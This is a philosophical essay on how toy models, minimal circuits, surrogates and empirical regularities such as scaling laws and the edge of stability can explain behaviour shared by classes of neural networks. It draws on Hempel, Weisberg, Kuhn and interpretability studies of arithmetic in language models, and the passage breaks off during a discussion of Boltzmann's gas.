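# Toy models and minimal circuits as explanations of classes of neural network behaviour

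## What is to be explained, and with what

Toy models and minimal circuits are simplified objects that researchers study to explain how artificial neural networks behave. A toy model is a very simple, strongly idealised system, such as an equation with an exact solution or a tiny network that does one artificial task. A minimal circuit is a part of a large trained network, cut back until removing anything more would destroy the behaviour under study. Physicists, ecologists and economists have long used toy models. Luczak's *Talk about toy models* (2017) uses the Kac ring, a simple system in statistical physics, to argue that a toy model can serve important purposes without representing anything.

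Toy models are attractive in deep learning because a large language model has billions of parameters, too many for anyone to follow, whereas a toy model may fit on a page. But people usually use them to draw conclusions about transformers, language models or deep networks in general, and the evidence is one small model that someone chose partly because it was easy to study.

### Networks and their training

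A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, in a series of steps called layers. Each layer contains units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a further number called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to the total:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of φ leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron is either inactive or active to some degree. Without a nonlinear φ, a stack of many layers could compute only what a single linear step could.

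Training sets the weights and biases, which together make up the network's parameters. They start at random values. A loss function then scores the network's errors on some examples as a single number L, and the training program works out, for every parameter, how L would change if that parameter moved slightly. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers L:

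θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the whole list of parameters, ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes and η is the size of the step. The program repeats this update many thousands of times, usually on a new handful of examples each time. Two runs that differ only in their seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, can end with quite different parameters. Nobody writes down a procedure for the task at any point. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the strategies its models acquire "arrive inscrutable to us".

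Most current language models are transformers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the design by following a single token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a short number. The network first replaces the token with a long list of numbers, its embedding. That list begins the token's residual stream, a running total that passes up through all the layers and to which each layer adds something. Two sorts of component do the adding:

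- Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each token so far, and where query and key match it copies information from the matching token into the current stream.
- MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") consist of ordinary neurons like the one above, and work within one token's stream.

The last step converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. When a network completes "36+59=", attention heads have to bring information about 36 and 59 to the position of the equals sign, because the network predicts the answer there. Researchers often find a direction in activation space that tracks a recognisable property of the input, such as "this number ends in 6", and they call that direction a feature.

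### Intervening on a component

A component's activity can correlate with a property that the network does not use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the information plays no role in how the pond works. They borrow a standard from the philosophy of causation, on which X directly causes Y if some change to X, with everything else held fixed, would change Y. Anyone with a copy of a network can make such changes at will, which is rarely possible with a brain.

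The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the experimenter removes or overwrites a component's activity, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and observes how the output changes. Ablation is imprecise because one neuron often helps represent several unrelated things, and silencing it disrupts them all. Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the network on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" while overwriting one component with its stored value from the French prompt. If the answer shifts from Berlin towards Paris, the component carries information that the answer depends on. Millière and Buckner call explanations based on such evidence mechanistic, and contrast them with covering-law explanations, which treat a case as an instance of a general regularity.

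### One output, one network, a class of networks

A question about a neural network may concern a single output, such as why a language model completes "36+59=" with 95. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) answered this question for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They found several paths running in parallel. In one, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for sums that end in 5. Other paths estimate the sum's rough size, giving something like "about 92". Together, these results give 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5. When the team set the "ends in 6" features to the negative of their normal value, the model answered 98, which is about the same size but has the last digit of 9+9. By the same reasoning, doing this to the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, because 6+6 ends in 2. The model answered 91, so the account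 is good but not exact.

An explanation of how a trained network computes 36+59 might not hold for 27+44, so an explanation of how that network adds has to cover the whole range of sums it can do. Ameisen and colleagues went on to examine all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found the same kinds of feature, connected in a more general version of the same pattern.

A third person may want to know why language models add in this way, regardless of who trained them. This person is asking about a behaviour shared by a whole set of networks, the target class, which includes many that nobody has examined and some that nobody has trained yet. It is less obvious what such an explanation is about.

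The philosopher Michael Weisberg offered an answer in *Simulation and Similarity* (2013). Some models have one particular target. In the 1950s, for example, opponents of a plan to dam San Francisco Bay argued their case with a model of that bay. A biologist's model of why sexual reproduction evolved is more general. *What are general models about?* (Elliott-Graves, 2022) reports Weisberg's view that this model is about "sex itself" rather than kangaroos or fungi. Weisberg constructs its target by taking all the species that reproduce sexually and keeping only the features they share. He calls the result a generalised target.

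Elliott-Graves objects that this runs together two uses of models. In the logistic equation of population growth, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), growth slows as the population N approaches K, the largest number the environment can support. Its inventors meant it for many actual populations, and fitted it to the people of New York and to laboratory fruit flies. It has many local targets, and "the generalised target" is only shorthand for them. In Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, agents move if fewer than about 30% of their neighbours are like them, and this mild preference is enough to produce separate blocks. Schelling, by contrast, had no real city in mind. His model has what Elliott-Graves calls a generic target, and shows how segregation could come about. She worries that people who confuse the two uses will expect a generic model to fit real cases, and will dismiss as detail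 the local factors that are the actual causes.

The worry carries over to neural networks, but Weisberg's notion is still useful if researchers name the shared features and check for them in each network. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Convergent Evolution* for the way language models represent numbers. They examined transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, networks of other designs, and older word embeddings. In every one, the embeddings of the numbers contained components that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, called Fourier features. A component of period 10 looks like a representation of the last digit, but its presence alone does not show that a system has learned one.

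Networks whose number embeddings share the same periodic components can differ in whether the last digit is usable. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested whether a simple linear classifier could recover a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 and a recent recurrent network, Gated DeltaNet, scored 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance although its period-10 component was stronger than the transformer's. A construction from their proof shows how this can happen. Each number is written as r + 10m, where r is the last digit, and its embedding is the single number Ar + Bm. The strength of the period-10 component depends only on A, but if A and B are both 1, the numbers 1 and 10 get the same embedding and no classifier can tell them apart.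 The same periods also appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The generalised target of this class therefore includes the periodic components but not a usable last digit, although a researcher who had looked only at transformers would have included both.

### Four stand-ins for a network that adds

Researchers usually study a simpler stand-in for a target class rather than the class itself. These stand-ins differ in what researchers compare them with and in what evidence could show them to be wrong.

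**A solvable equation.** Ameisen and colleagues give a short derivation about any neuron that adds up separate contributions from two operands. Let f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + b be the total that reaches the neuron, and let the neuron fire when the total is above zero. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same contributions. If the neuron fires for 1+4 and for 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right is positive too, and the neuron also fires for 1+3 or for 2+4. No such neuron can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. Some intermediate step has to exist, and in Haiku it takes the form of features that respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

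The result applies to every network that meets the premise, including those nobody has examined. No experiment could refute the algebra, but an experiment or a look at the design can show that a given network does not meet the premise. For example, many language models have gated neurons, which multiply two totals together. For whole numbers x and y, the product (x + y − 4.5)(5.5 − x − y) is positive only when x + y is exactly 5.

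A toy model can be a real but small network trained on an artificial task. The transformer in *Assign and Add* (2026) has two layers with one attention head each, and the first layer has no MLP. Its task is to look up the values assigned to variables and add them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer trained to multiply modulo a prime, which means giving the remainder when the product is divided by that prime. The network turns multiplication into addition using a counterpart of the logarithm. The same mechanism appeared for ten different primes and, for the prime 113, in about 80% of seeds.

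An explanation of such a network can be correct without describing how large language models do the same task. Researchers first test it on the small network, for instance by ablation, and must then check separately whether it holds for large models. For addition, it often does not. Small transformers can learn to add on a cycle in a single step, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, takes two steps when it reasons about weekdays, months or hours. To find the month five months after October, for example, it first computes 10 + 5 = 15 and then maps 15 to March. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that the method also depends on training. Models that had already learned from ordinary text combined slowly varying features, for the size of the answer, with rapidly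 varying ones, for properties such as whether it is odd or even. Models trained from scratch on addition alone used only the slowly varying features and were less accurate.

Choices that seem to be made only for convenience can change the result. In the later experiments by Fu and colleagues, networks trained from scratch developed circular number representations when the sums spanned several tokens. When each number fitted into one token, whether the networks developed these representations depended on the optimizer, the variant of gradient descent used to train them.

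A **surrogate** is a simple model built to imitate a given network. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, writes the aim as M(x) ≈ f(x), where f is the network and M the simpler model, and points out that the target of M is another model, whereas a toy model in science usually concerns something in the world. Checking that the outputs match is the obvious test of a surrogate, but a weak one. A pocket calculator matches any network that adds without error, but it does not show whether the network uses separate paths to compute a sum's rough size and its last digit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make the general point that a task can usually be done by many different algorithms, so success at the task does not show which one is being used.

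The account of 36+59 came from a surrogate that imitates the network's internal steps as well as its outputs. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the output of every MLP layer with a small number of active features. For an 18-layer test model, their largest version picked the same next token as the model on 50% of a set of fairly hard prompts. The surrogate's internal steps could still differ considerably from the network's, so they made their changes to "ends in 6" in Haiku itself. If the network responds to a change in a way the surrogate does not predict, the surrogate is wrong about the mechanism, however well its outputs match.

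A circuit is a subset of an existing network's components and connections, and nothing new is trained. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a circuit for arithmetic in Llama3-8B. The researchers replaced the activation of each component outside the proposed circuit with its average over all their arithmetic prompts, then measured how much of the full model's behaviour remained. This tests the circuit's faithfulness, meaning whether it still produces the behaviour without the rest of the network. Very few attention heads mattered, but most of the MLP layers did.

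*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) divided the network more finely, into groups of neurons. For 347+231 it found separate groups for the units, the tens and the hundreds, and altering the units group changed only the units digit of the answer. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide up a network, and on their view both divisions could be valid for different purposes. However a network is divided, each test of a circuit covers only that network. *Modular Arithmetic* found digit groups in a wide range of models, which is good evidence about those models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* is more cautious and says that its mechanism cannot be assumed to exist outside Llama-3.1-8B.

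### From the stand-in to the class

Similar outcomes are not enough to justify conclusions about a target from a model, as Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation shows. Weisberg compared a run of the model with a census map of Philadelphia, and in both, 75% of neighbours were of the same race. Weisberg holds that a highly idealised model need not be true of its target or share its exact structure, and that similarity is the relation to look for. Elliott-Graves replies that the match leaves the cause open, because sociologists have a well-documented rival explanation in deliberate government policy, such as redlining. The model shows that mild preferences could have produced the pattern on the map, but establishing whether they did requires evidence about Philadelphia itself.

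With networks, the step from the stand-in to its target is longer, because the claim covers a whole class and the stand-in is often a single object. If anything justifies this step, it might be a law that holds for both, a proof that nearly all networks in the class behave alike, a demonstration that the differences between the stand-in and the networks do not matter, or just a likeness close enough to trust.

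## Covering laws and the regularities of neural networks

If one law governed both a toy model and every network in a target class, nobody would have to show that the toy model resembles the networks, because the law would have the same implications for any network that met the same conditions as the toy model. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) gives the classic account of how laws explain.

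### Explanation by derivation

Their opening example is a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury, so the column falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. This account combines particular facts (the tube is glass, the water is hot) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the column will drop and then rise. In general:

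C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular conditions)
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
Therefore E (a description of what happened)

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek *nomos*, "law". Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on a sound explanation:

1. E follows logically from the premises.
2. The premises include at least one general law, and the derivation fails without it.
3. Experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test the premises.
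4. The premises are true.

They considered weakening the last condition to "well confirmed". But then an explanation could be correct while the evidence favoured it and stop being correct when new evidence came in. They thought it more natural to conclude that it had never been correct. They also held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, so a full explanation of an event could have been used to predict it.

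A law, unlike an accidental generalisation, supports claims about cases that never arise. In *The First Decade (1948-57)*, Salmon compares the statement that no sphere of gold has a mass above 100,000 kg with the statement that no sphere of enriched uranium does. Both are presumably true, but only the one about uranium is a law. Nobody could assemble such a sphere, because a few kilograms are enough to start a chain reaction. Every language model that Fu and colleagues examined had number embeddings with a component of period 10, but this is a law only if the models that people train next year would have one too.

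Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, added a statistical version. Suppose that most people with a streptococcal infection recover quickly if they take penicillin, and that Jones took it and recovered. Hempel counts this as an explanation because the premises make Jones's recovery highly probable, even though they don't entail it. He also allowed explanations that derive a narrow statistical regularity from a broader one. The mechanism for modular multiplication that appeared in about 80% of seeds would support the first kind of explanation for any one of those runs. The remaining runs would have no explanation, and it would still be unclear what about the seeds made the difference.

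### Deriving a regularity

A behaviour shared by a class of networks is a regularity, so E has to be a general statement. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, treats questions about whole classes of models as requests for "theoretical explanations", which need different tools from explanations of single outputs. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that laws could explain regularities as well as events, as Newton's laws explain Galileo's law of free fall. But they restricted their formal definition to single events and explained why in a footnote.

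Let K stand for Kepler's laws of planetary motion and B for Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. "K and B" is a true general law, stronger than K, and K follows from it. Yet nobody would accept this derivation as an explanation of why planets obey Kepler's laws, since it derives K from itself and Boyle's law plays no part. Deriving Kepler's laws from Newton's does explain them, but Hempel and Oppenheim had no criterion that separated the two derivations. Salmon lists the explanation of laws among the tasks they left unfinished.

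Hempel's later remarks on Newton suggest a practical test, if not a definition. Strictly speaking, Newton's theory contradicts Galileo's law that a falling body accelerates at a constant rate, because it implies that the acceleration grows very slightly as the body nears the ground. The theory therefore implies that Galileo's law is almost exactly right over short distances, and shows where it will fail. It also covers comets, tides and pendulums. Adding Boyle's law to Kepler's laws achieves nothing comparable, because Kepler's laws follow from the combination unchanged.

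Another approach is Philip Kitcher's, on which good explanations unify by deriving many kinds of conclusion from a few patterns of argument. Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, applies this to a network that rates the density of breast tissue in medical images. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher had argued that such a network is explainable in Hempel's sense, because one can derive its answer from its weights, the input image and the rule that it outputs the most probable category. Prasetya accepts the derivation but objects that it needs an enormous number of premises and covers only one narrow task. This is a bigger problem when the aim is to explain a class of networks, because a derivation from one network's weights has no bearing on a second network trained on the same images from a different seed.

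### Shadows, models and mechanisms

A derivation can meet all four conditions and still fail to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts the standard example of a flagpole. One can derive the length of its shadow from its height, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines. One can equally well derive the height from the shadow, but the shadow isn't the reason why the pole is that tall. A derivation can also rest on irrelevant premises. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones takes them, so it follows that he will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Similarly, a law about transformers would be just as reliable if it were restricted to transformers trained on Tuesdays, even though the day is irrelevant.

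Nancy Cartwright objects to the requirement of truth. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), she argues that the fundamental laws physicists use in explanations are not true of real objects. The law of gravitation, for example, does not give the actual force between two masses that also carry electric charge. On her view, the explanatory laws hold exactly only in models that physicists construct to fit them, while the laws that describe real things accurately are too specific to explain much. If she is right, demanding exact truth would rule out most explanations in physics, and it would be odd to demand it of explanations in deep learning.

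Mechanists reject the idea that explaining something means deriving it from a law. For Millière and Buckner, a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what each part does and how their organisation produces the phenomenon, and it shows where to intervene. They point out that one could, in principle, write out a language model as one gigantic mathematical function, but that this would be useless as an explanation of what the model does in a particular context. The same objection applies to the derivation from the breast-imaging network's weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes causal mechanisms in its definition of the field.

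Mechanists can handle the flagpole case, since changing the shadow does not change the pole. They have more difficulty explaining a whole class of systems. Opening one clock shows how that clock works, but extending the account to other clocks requires a generalisation about how people build clocks. Such a generalisation can have exceptions. Biologists explain a great deal with Mendel's law of segregation, under which each of an organism's two versions of a gene has an even chance of entering an egg or sperm cell, although some genes are passed on more than half the time. Philosophers disagree about whether to call a generalisation like this a law. For neural networks, the looser usage seems more practical, so that a regularity is a law over a stated domain if it would also hold for networks in that domain that nobody has trained yet.

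### Scaling laws

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, collect several regularities that researchers found by measurement. They compare them with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which people also discovered well before anyone could derive them. The best known are neural scaling laws, which relate a network's loss on new data to its size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation. For a network with N parameters the usual form is

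L(N) = E + A/N^α

where E is the loss that remains however large the network becomes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who published such laws for language models in 2020, left out E and found an α of about 0.076. At that value, a network with ten times the parameters has about 16% less loss.

The scaling law and a network's size N approximately entail its loss, so deriving the loss from them fits Hempel's form of explanation. Solving the equation for N and "explaining" the network's size by its loss would also fit that form, just as deriving a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow does. In this case, experiments settle the direction of explanation, because researchers choose N and then observe the loss.

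Even in the right direction, the explanation is thin, as an example from Hempel shows. When ice floating in a glass of water melts, the water level stays the same. Archimedes' principle and the conservation of mass explain this, since the ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into exactly that much water. These laws imply a much narrower one, that whenever ice floats in a glass of water at room temperature, the level stays the same as the ice melts. Hempel calls this a minimal covering law and grants that one could use it to explain what happened in a particular glass. A fitted power law is like this narrow law would be if nobody knew Archimedes' principle. The fitted curve can't explain why networks in general follow a power law, because it is the thing to be explained.

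There are candidates for the missing principle. According to *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), the power law comes from the data. Realistic datasets contain a few strong patterns and a long tail of weaker ones, whose strengths themselves fall off as a power law. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Let the k-th strongest pattern add 1/k^(1+α) to the loss until the network learns it, and let a network with N parameters learn the N strongest. The remaining loss is the sum over all the patterns after the N-th, which for large N is about

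1/(αN^α)

This is a power law with exponent α. Unlike "K and B", the derivation also implies that data with a different spread of patterns should give a different curve. The same essay reports that this is easy to arrange with synthetic data, and that on random Gaussian data the error falls with a square root instead. If this explanation is complete, then "transformers obey a power law" resembles the birth-control pills example, because the transformer does not produce the power law.

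This explanation is probably incomplete. Simon and colleagues list rival explanations, including the dimension of the data and superposition, and cite evidence that the architecture and optimizer may also matter. They conclude that no existing framework can reliably predict the exponents in advance for realistic networks.

The domain is also narrower than the word "law" suggests. The curves hold within one family of architectures, and people keep changing architectures and training methods. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well its models predict text before any later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to that record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Scaling laws relate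 loss to resources, not dates, so this bend does not refute them. But nobody could have predicted it from a curve fitted to the earlier models without also knowing what OpenAI was going to change.

Scaling laws are therefore laws in the relaxed sense. Each holds for one family of networks trained in one way, over the range of sizes tested and probably somewhat beyond it. They are valuable for prediction, and Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But people can forecast with a scaling law while disagreeing about why it holds, which counts against Hempel and Oppenheim's pairing of prediction with explanation.

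### The edge of stability

Another regularity concerns the shape of the loss around the network's current parameters. Take a single parameter θ with loss ½sθ², where s is the curvature. The slope is sθ, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

θ ← θ − ηsθ = (1 − ηs)θ

The parameter θ approaches the minimum at zero only if 1 − ηs lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature s must be below 2/η. At η = 0.1, the limit is 20. With a curvature of 15, each step multiplies θ by −0.5, so θ alternates in sign but converges to zero. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5 and θ diverges.

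A real network has a different curvature in every direction, and its sharpness is the largest of these. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that training can work even when the sharpness doesn't stay safely below 2/η. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using every training example at each step. At each learning rate, the sharpness climbed to 2/η and then hovered at or just above it, while the loss kept falling over the longer run. Simon and colleagues report the same pattern for typical networks trained this way.

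Researchers understand the hovering fairly well. Suppose that the curvature along x depends on a further parameter y, so that the loss is ½s(y)x². The updates are then

x ← (1 − ηs)x
y ← y − ½ηs′(y)x²

where s′ is the slope of s. Once s passes 2/η, the swings in x grow. But the step in y grows with x², and it always points towards lower curvature. Sooner or later s drops below 2/η and the swings die down again. Alex Damian and colleagues worked out a more general account of this feedback in 2022, and later work makes quantitative predictions of the path that the parameters take, which experiments closely match.

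This is a better explanation than a fitted curve because it derives the number 2/η instead of estimating it, and it identifies a process that an experimenter can disturb. Changing the learning rate changes the plateau, so the regularity supports claims about runs that nobody has done. The law isn't universal, though. In a single-layer linear network with a squared-error loss, the data alone fix the curvature, so training cannot sharpen it. The law in this form also does not apply to training on small batches of examples, which is how most large models train.

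It is not yet known why the sharpness rises. Mathematicians have proved that it does in deep linear networks, but Simon and colleagues know of no quantitative explanation that fits realistic nonlinear ones. Räz discusses a similar case, a proof that certain simple linear networks never get stuck in poor solutions during training. He regards it as a how-possibly explanation, because it is unclear whether the same reasons apply to deep nonlinear networks. The proofs about rising sharpness seem to be how-possibly explanations too. The law also does not describe what the network learns, since two networks could hover at the same sharpness while using different methods.

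### A conserved quantity

The third candidate has an exact derivation. Take a network with two weights and no nonlinear step, whose output is w₂·w₁·x. Only the product of the weights affects the output. Suppose that the correct product is 6, and let the loss be ½(w₁w₂ − 6)². Write e for the error w₁w₂ − 6. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, so each weight changes continuously at a rate equal to minus its slope:

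dw₁/dt = −e·w₂
dw₂/dt = −e·w₁

The rate of change of w₁² − w₂² is then

2w₁(−e·w₂) − 2w₂(−e·w₁) = 0

w₁² − w₂² keeps its starting value throughout training. Infinitely many pairs of weights have the product 6, including (6, 1), (2, 3) and (12, ½), and all of them minimize the loss. If training starts from (√5, 0), the difference of squares stays at 5. Training ends when w₁w₂ = 6, and putting w₂ = 6/w₁ into w₁² − w₂² = 5 gives w₁⁴ − 5w₁² − 36 = 0, so w₁² = 9. Because w₁² can never fall below 5, w₁ cannot pass through zero and change sign, so training ends at (3, 2).

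This fits Hempel and Oppenheim's schema as well as the thermometer example does, with the starting weights and the target as conditions and the equations of gradient flow as the law. In deep linear networks, the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ is likewise constant for the weight matrices of the first two layers, as is the corresponding matrix for each later pair of adjacent layers. These quantities are conserved because of a symmetry. In the two-weight case, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged. Simon and colleagues describe how later work traced similar conserved quantities to similar symmetries in nonlinear networks, including networks whose neurons turn negative totals into zero, and in the query and key matrices of attention heads. The derivation passes the test that "K and B" failed, because one principle covers many architectures and shows why each has the conserved quantity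 it has.

Cartwright's point applies here, though, since nobody trains a network with infinitely small steps. For an ordinary step of size η, the same algebra gives

new (w₁² − w₂²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (w₁² − w₂²)

With η = 0.01, the first step from (√5, 0) lowers the difference from 5 to 4.982, and training ends near (2.98, 2.01). The law holds exactly only for the idealised process, but we can use it to work out how far a real run will stray from it. Weight decay, which many training programs include, breaks the law more severely. It continually shrinks all the weights by a small fraction, so the difference of squares falls towards zero. Choosing examples at random at each step also breaks the law, but weakly and in predictable ways.

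The conservation law applies to gradient flow in networks with the right symmetry, and there it has the best claim of the three to be called a law. Its predictions also depend the most on the starting conditions. It selects (3, 2) only because training began at (√5, 0), and it has no bearing on whether a network that fits its training data will do well on anything else.

For a whole class of networks, the starting weights are random. If both weights start very close to zero, the difference of their squares does too, and training ends near (2.45, 2.45) or (−2.45, −2.45), with the two weights almost equal in size. But weights that start as exact opposites, such as 0.01 and −0.01, shrink together towards zero, and the network never learns the task. The conservation law allows both outcomes. Explaining why people see only balanced solutions also requires the premise that exact opposites make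 up a vanishing share of the possible starting points, which is a claim about typical cases and not a law.

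## Explanation by typical cases

"Typical" can mean two different things. A biologist may study one laboratory strain of fruit fly closely and treat it as typical of insects, hoping that other insects work in much the same way. The strain is then an exemplar, a well-studied case that serves as the pattern for others. A physicist who says that gases typically spread out means that nearly every possible arrangement of the molecules leads to spreading. This is a claim about typicality, the property of holding for nearly all members of a set. The two senses are easy to confuse, since "a typical transformer" may mean only the transformer that somebody happened to study.

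### Exemplars

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave exemplars a central place in his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. These are solved problems that students work through and then learn to recognise in other forms. A law such as f = ma is of little use until someone knows which forces and accelerations to put into it. For a falling body it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), for a pendulum it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²), and for more complicated systems the resemblance to f = ma is harder to see. Kuhn thought people learn to apply the law from examples rather than from further rules.

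Kuhn's historical case begins with Galileo, who found that a ball rolling down one slope climbs to the same height on the next, and who saw a pendulum as a similar system. Christiaan Huygens then worked out how a solid body swings by imagining it as many small pendulums joined together. Daniel Bernoulli worked out how fast water leaves a hole in a tank by likening the water to Huygens's pendulum. A general principle about how far a falling weight can rise again covers all these problems, but Kuhn argued it would have meant very little to someone who had not seen the examples.

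William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen argue in *Explanation: A Mechanist Alternative* (2005) that biologists mostly explain things by describing mechanisms, which they work out in one or a few species. They then generalise by finding out how closely other cases resemble the first, without having to state a law that covers them all. For example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse in 1952 using a squid nerve fibre thick enough to take an electrode. Sodium ions rush in and raise the voltage, then potassium ions flow out and lower it. Mammals have the same kind of impulse, but rabbit nerve has hardly any potassium current at the gaps in the insulation where the impulse renews itself.

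Squid are convenient to study, as small networks are, but convenience is not evidence that a species is representative. The same organism can also be representative for one question and not for another. Jacques Monod liked to say that what is true of the bacterium *E. coli* is true of the elephant. That is almost exactly right for the genetic code but wrong for the operon, a row of neighbouring genes that the cell switches on and off together, which is common in bacteria and rare in animals.

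Common descent gives biologists a reason beyond resemblance to expect some results to carry over between species. If a mechanism evolved before two lineages split, both probably have it unless one has lost it. Neural networks generally don't descend from a common ancestor, although many share a design, a training method and much of their training text. Networks that developers make by further training an existing network are an exception, because they inherit from it.

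### What an analogy explains

Hempel argued that a resemblance explains nothing by itself. His main example is the comparison between water in a pipe and current in a wire, of a kind that nineteenth-century physicists were fond of. The volume V of water that passes each second is proportional to the difference in pressure between the ends of the pipe, and the current I is proportional to the difference in voltage:

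V = c(p₁ − p₂)
I = k(v₁ − v₂)

Both c and k are inversely proportional to length, so one can turn one set of laws into the other by exchanging the terms. For Hempel, the analogy consists only in this match between laws. The match does not extend to radius, since doubling the radius of the pipe lets through sixteen times as much water, while doubling the radius of the wire gives only four times the current. The statement "the pipe is a model of the wire" is therefore incomplete unless one specifies which laws it refers to.

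Hempel concludes that explanations can always do without analogies. To establish an analogy, someone must first find the laws of the new system, and those laws then explain its behaviour directly. He grants that analogies save work. Gauss developed the mathematics of inverse-square forces once, for gravity, electricity and magnetism. Analogies can also suggest where to look. Norbert Wiener knew that machines governed by feedback can oscillate wildly. Comparing deliberate human movement with such a machine, he asked whether people have a similar disorder, and found it in patients who overshoot when they reach for an object and then swing back and forth.

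Another of Hempel's cases is closer to small neural networks. In the early twentieth century Stéphane Leduc used simple chemicals to produce growths that looked like plants, took in material from their surroundings and repaired some kinds of damage. The growths were counterexamples to the claim that purely physical and chemical systems could not do such things. But Leduc had no laws to explain their shapes, and no evidence that the same laws shape real plants. His growths support a how-possibly explanation, and so does a small network that learns a task by some neat method, since it proves that training can produce the method.

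Hempel seems right that the laws do the explaining. But researchers do not yet know the laws or mechanisms of large language models, and if they did, they would not need the small network. An exemplar can give them a hypothesis specific enough to test. To that extent Kuhn's point holds, because a researcher who has seen a mechanism once knows what to look for.

### Mice, peas and small networks

Interpretability researchers disagree about how soon a result from a small network has to be tested in large language models. People who study small networks complain that reviewers keep asking for proof that their results will hold in large ones. Some of them think this is a mistake and cite Judah Folkman, whose drugs cured cancer in mice by stopping tumours from growing blood vessels. Folkman told a reporter, in effect, that the result was only about mice, but doctors now treat a great many people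 with drugs of this kind. These researchers see small networks as model organisms, like Folkman's mice or Mendel's peas. A researcher who knows what task a small network performs can sometimes trace the whole computation, and this skill is worth having before attempting a large model.

Other researchers think the usual failing is the opposite one. In their experience, people build elegant theories on toy models and never check them in a real language model, where things are much messier. A toy model may also have a property that no current large model has but that later ones will acquire, so a theory that fails the check today could still hold for later models.

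Much of this disagreement goes away once a paper states which networks its conclusion is about. Folkman's claim about mice needed no human trial, but a claim about people did, and many treatments that work in mice fail in people. Likewise, a conclusion about two-layer transformers can stand without any test on a large model. The historical examples are also a biased sample, because people remember the exemplars that worked. After peas, Mendel turned to hawkweed, which did not give him the same ratios because it mostly sets seed without fertilisation, which nobody knew at the time.

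### Boltzmann's gas

Typicality explanations come from physics, where the standard example is a gas that starts in the left half of a box and spreads to fill it. The laws of motion also allow the reverse. If someone could reverse the velocity of every molecule just after the gas had spread, the molecules would retrace their paths and gather on the left again. In the nineteenth century, Johann Loschmidt raised this as an objection to Ludwig Boltzmann, who was trying to derive the spreading from the motion of molecules.

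Boltzmann replied that such arrangements exist but are extraordinarily rare. Goldstein explains how to count them in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*. A microstate lists the position and velocity of every molecule. Letting one molecule use the whole box instead of half doubles the volume of possible microstates, so for N molecules the volume grows by a factor of 2^N. With ten molecules, one microstate in 1,024 has all of them on the left. With a hundred, it is about one in 10³⁰, and a real gas may have 10²⁰ molecules.

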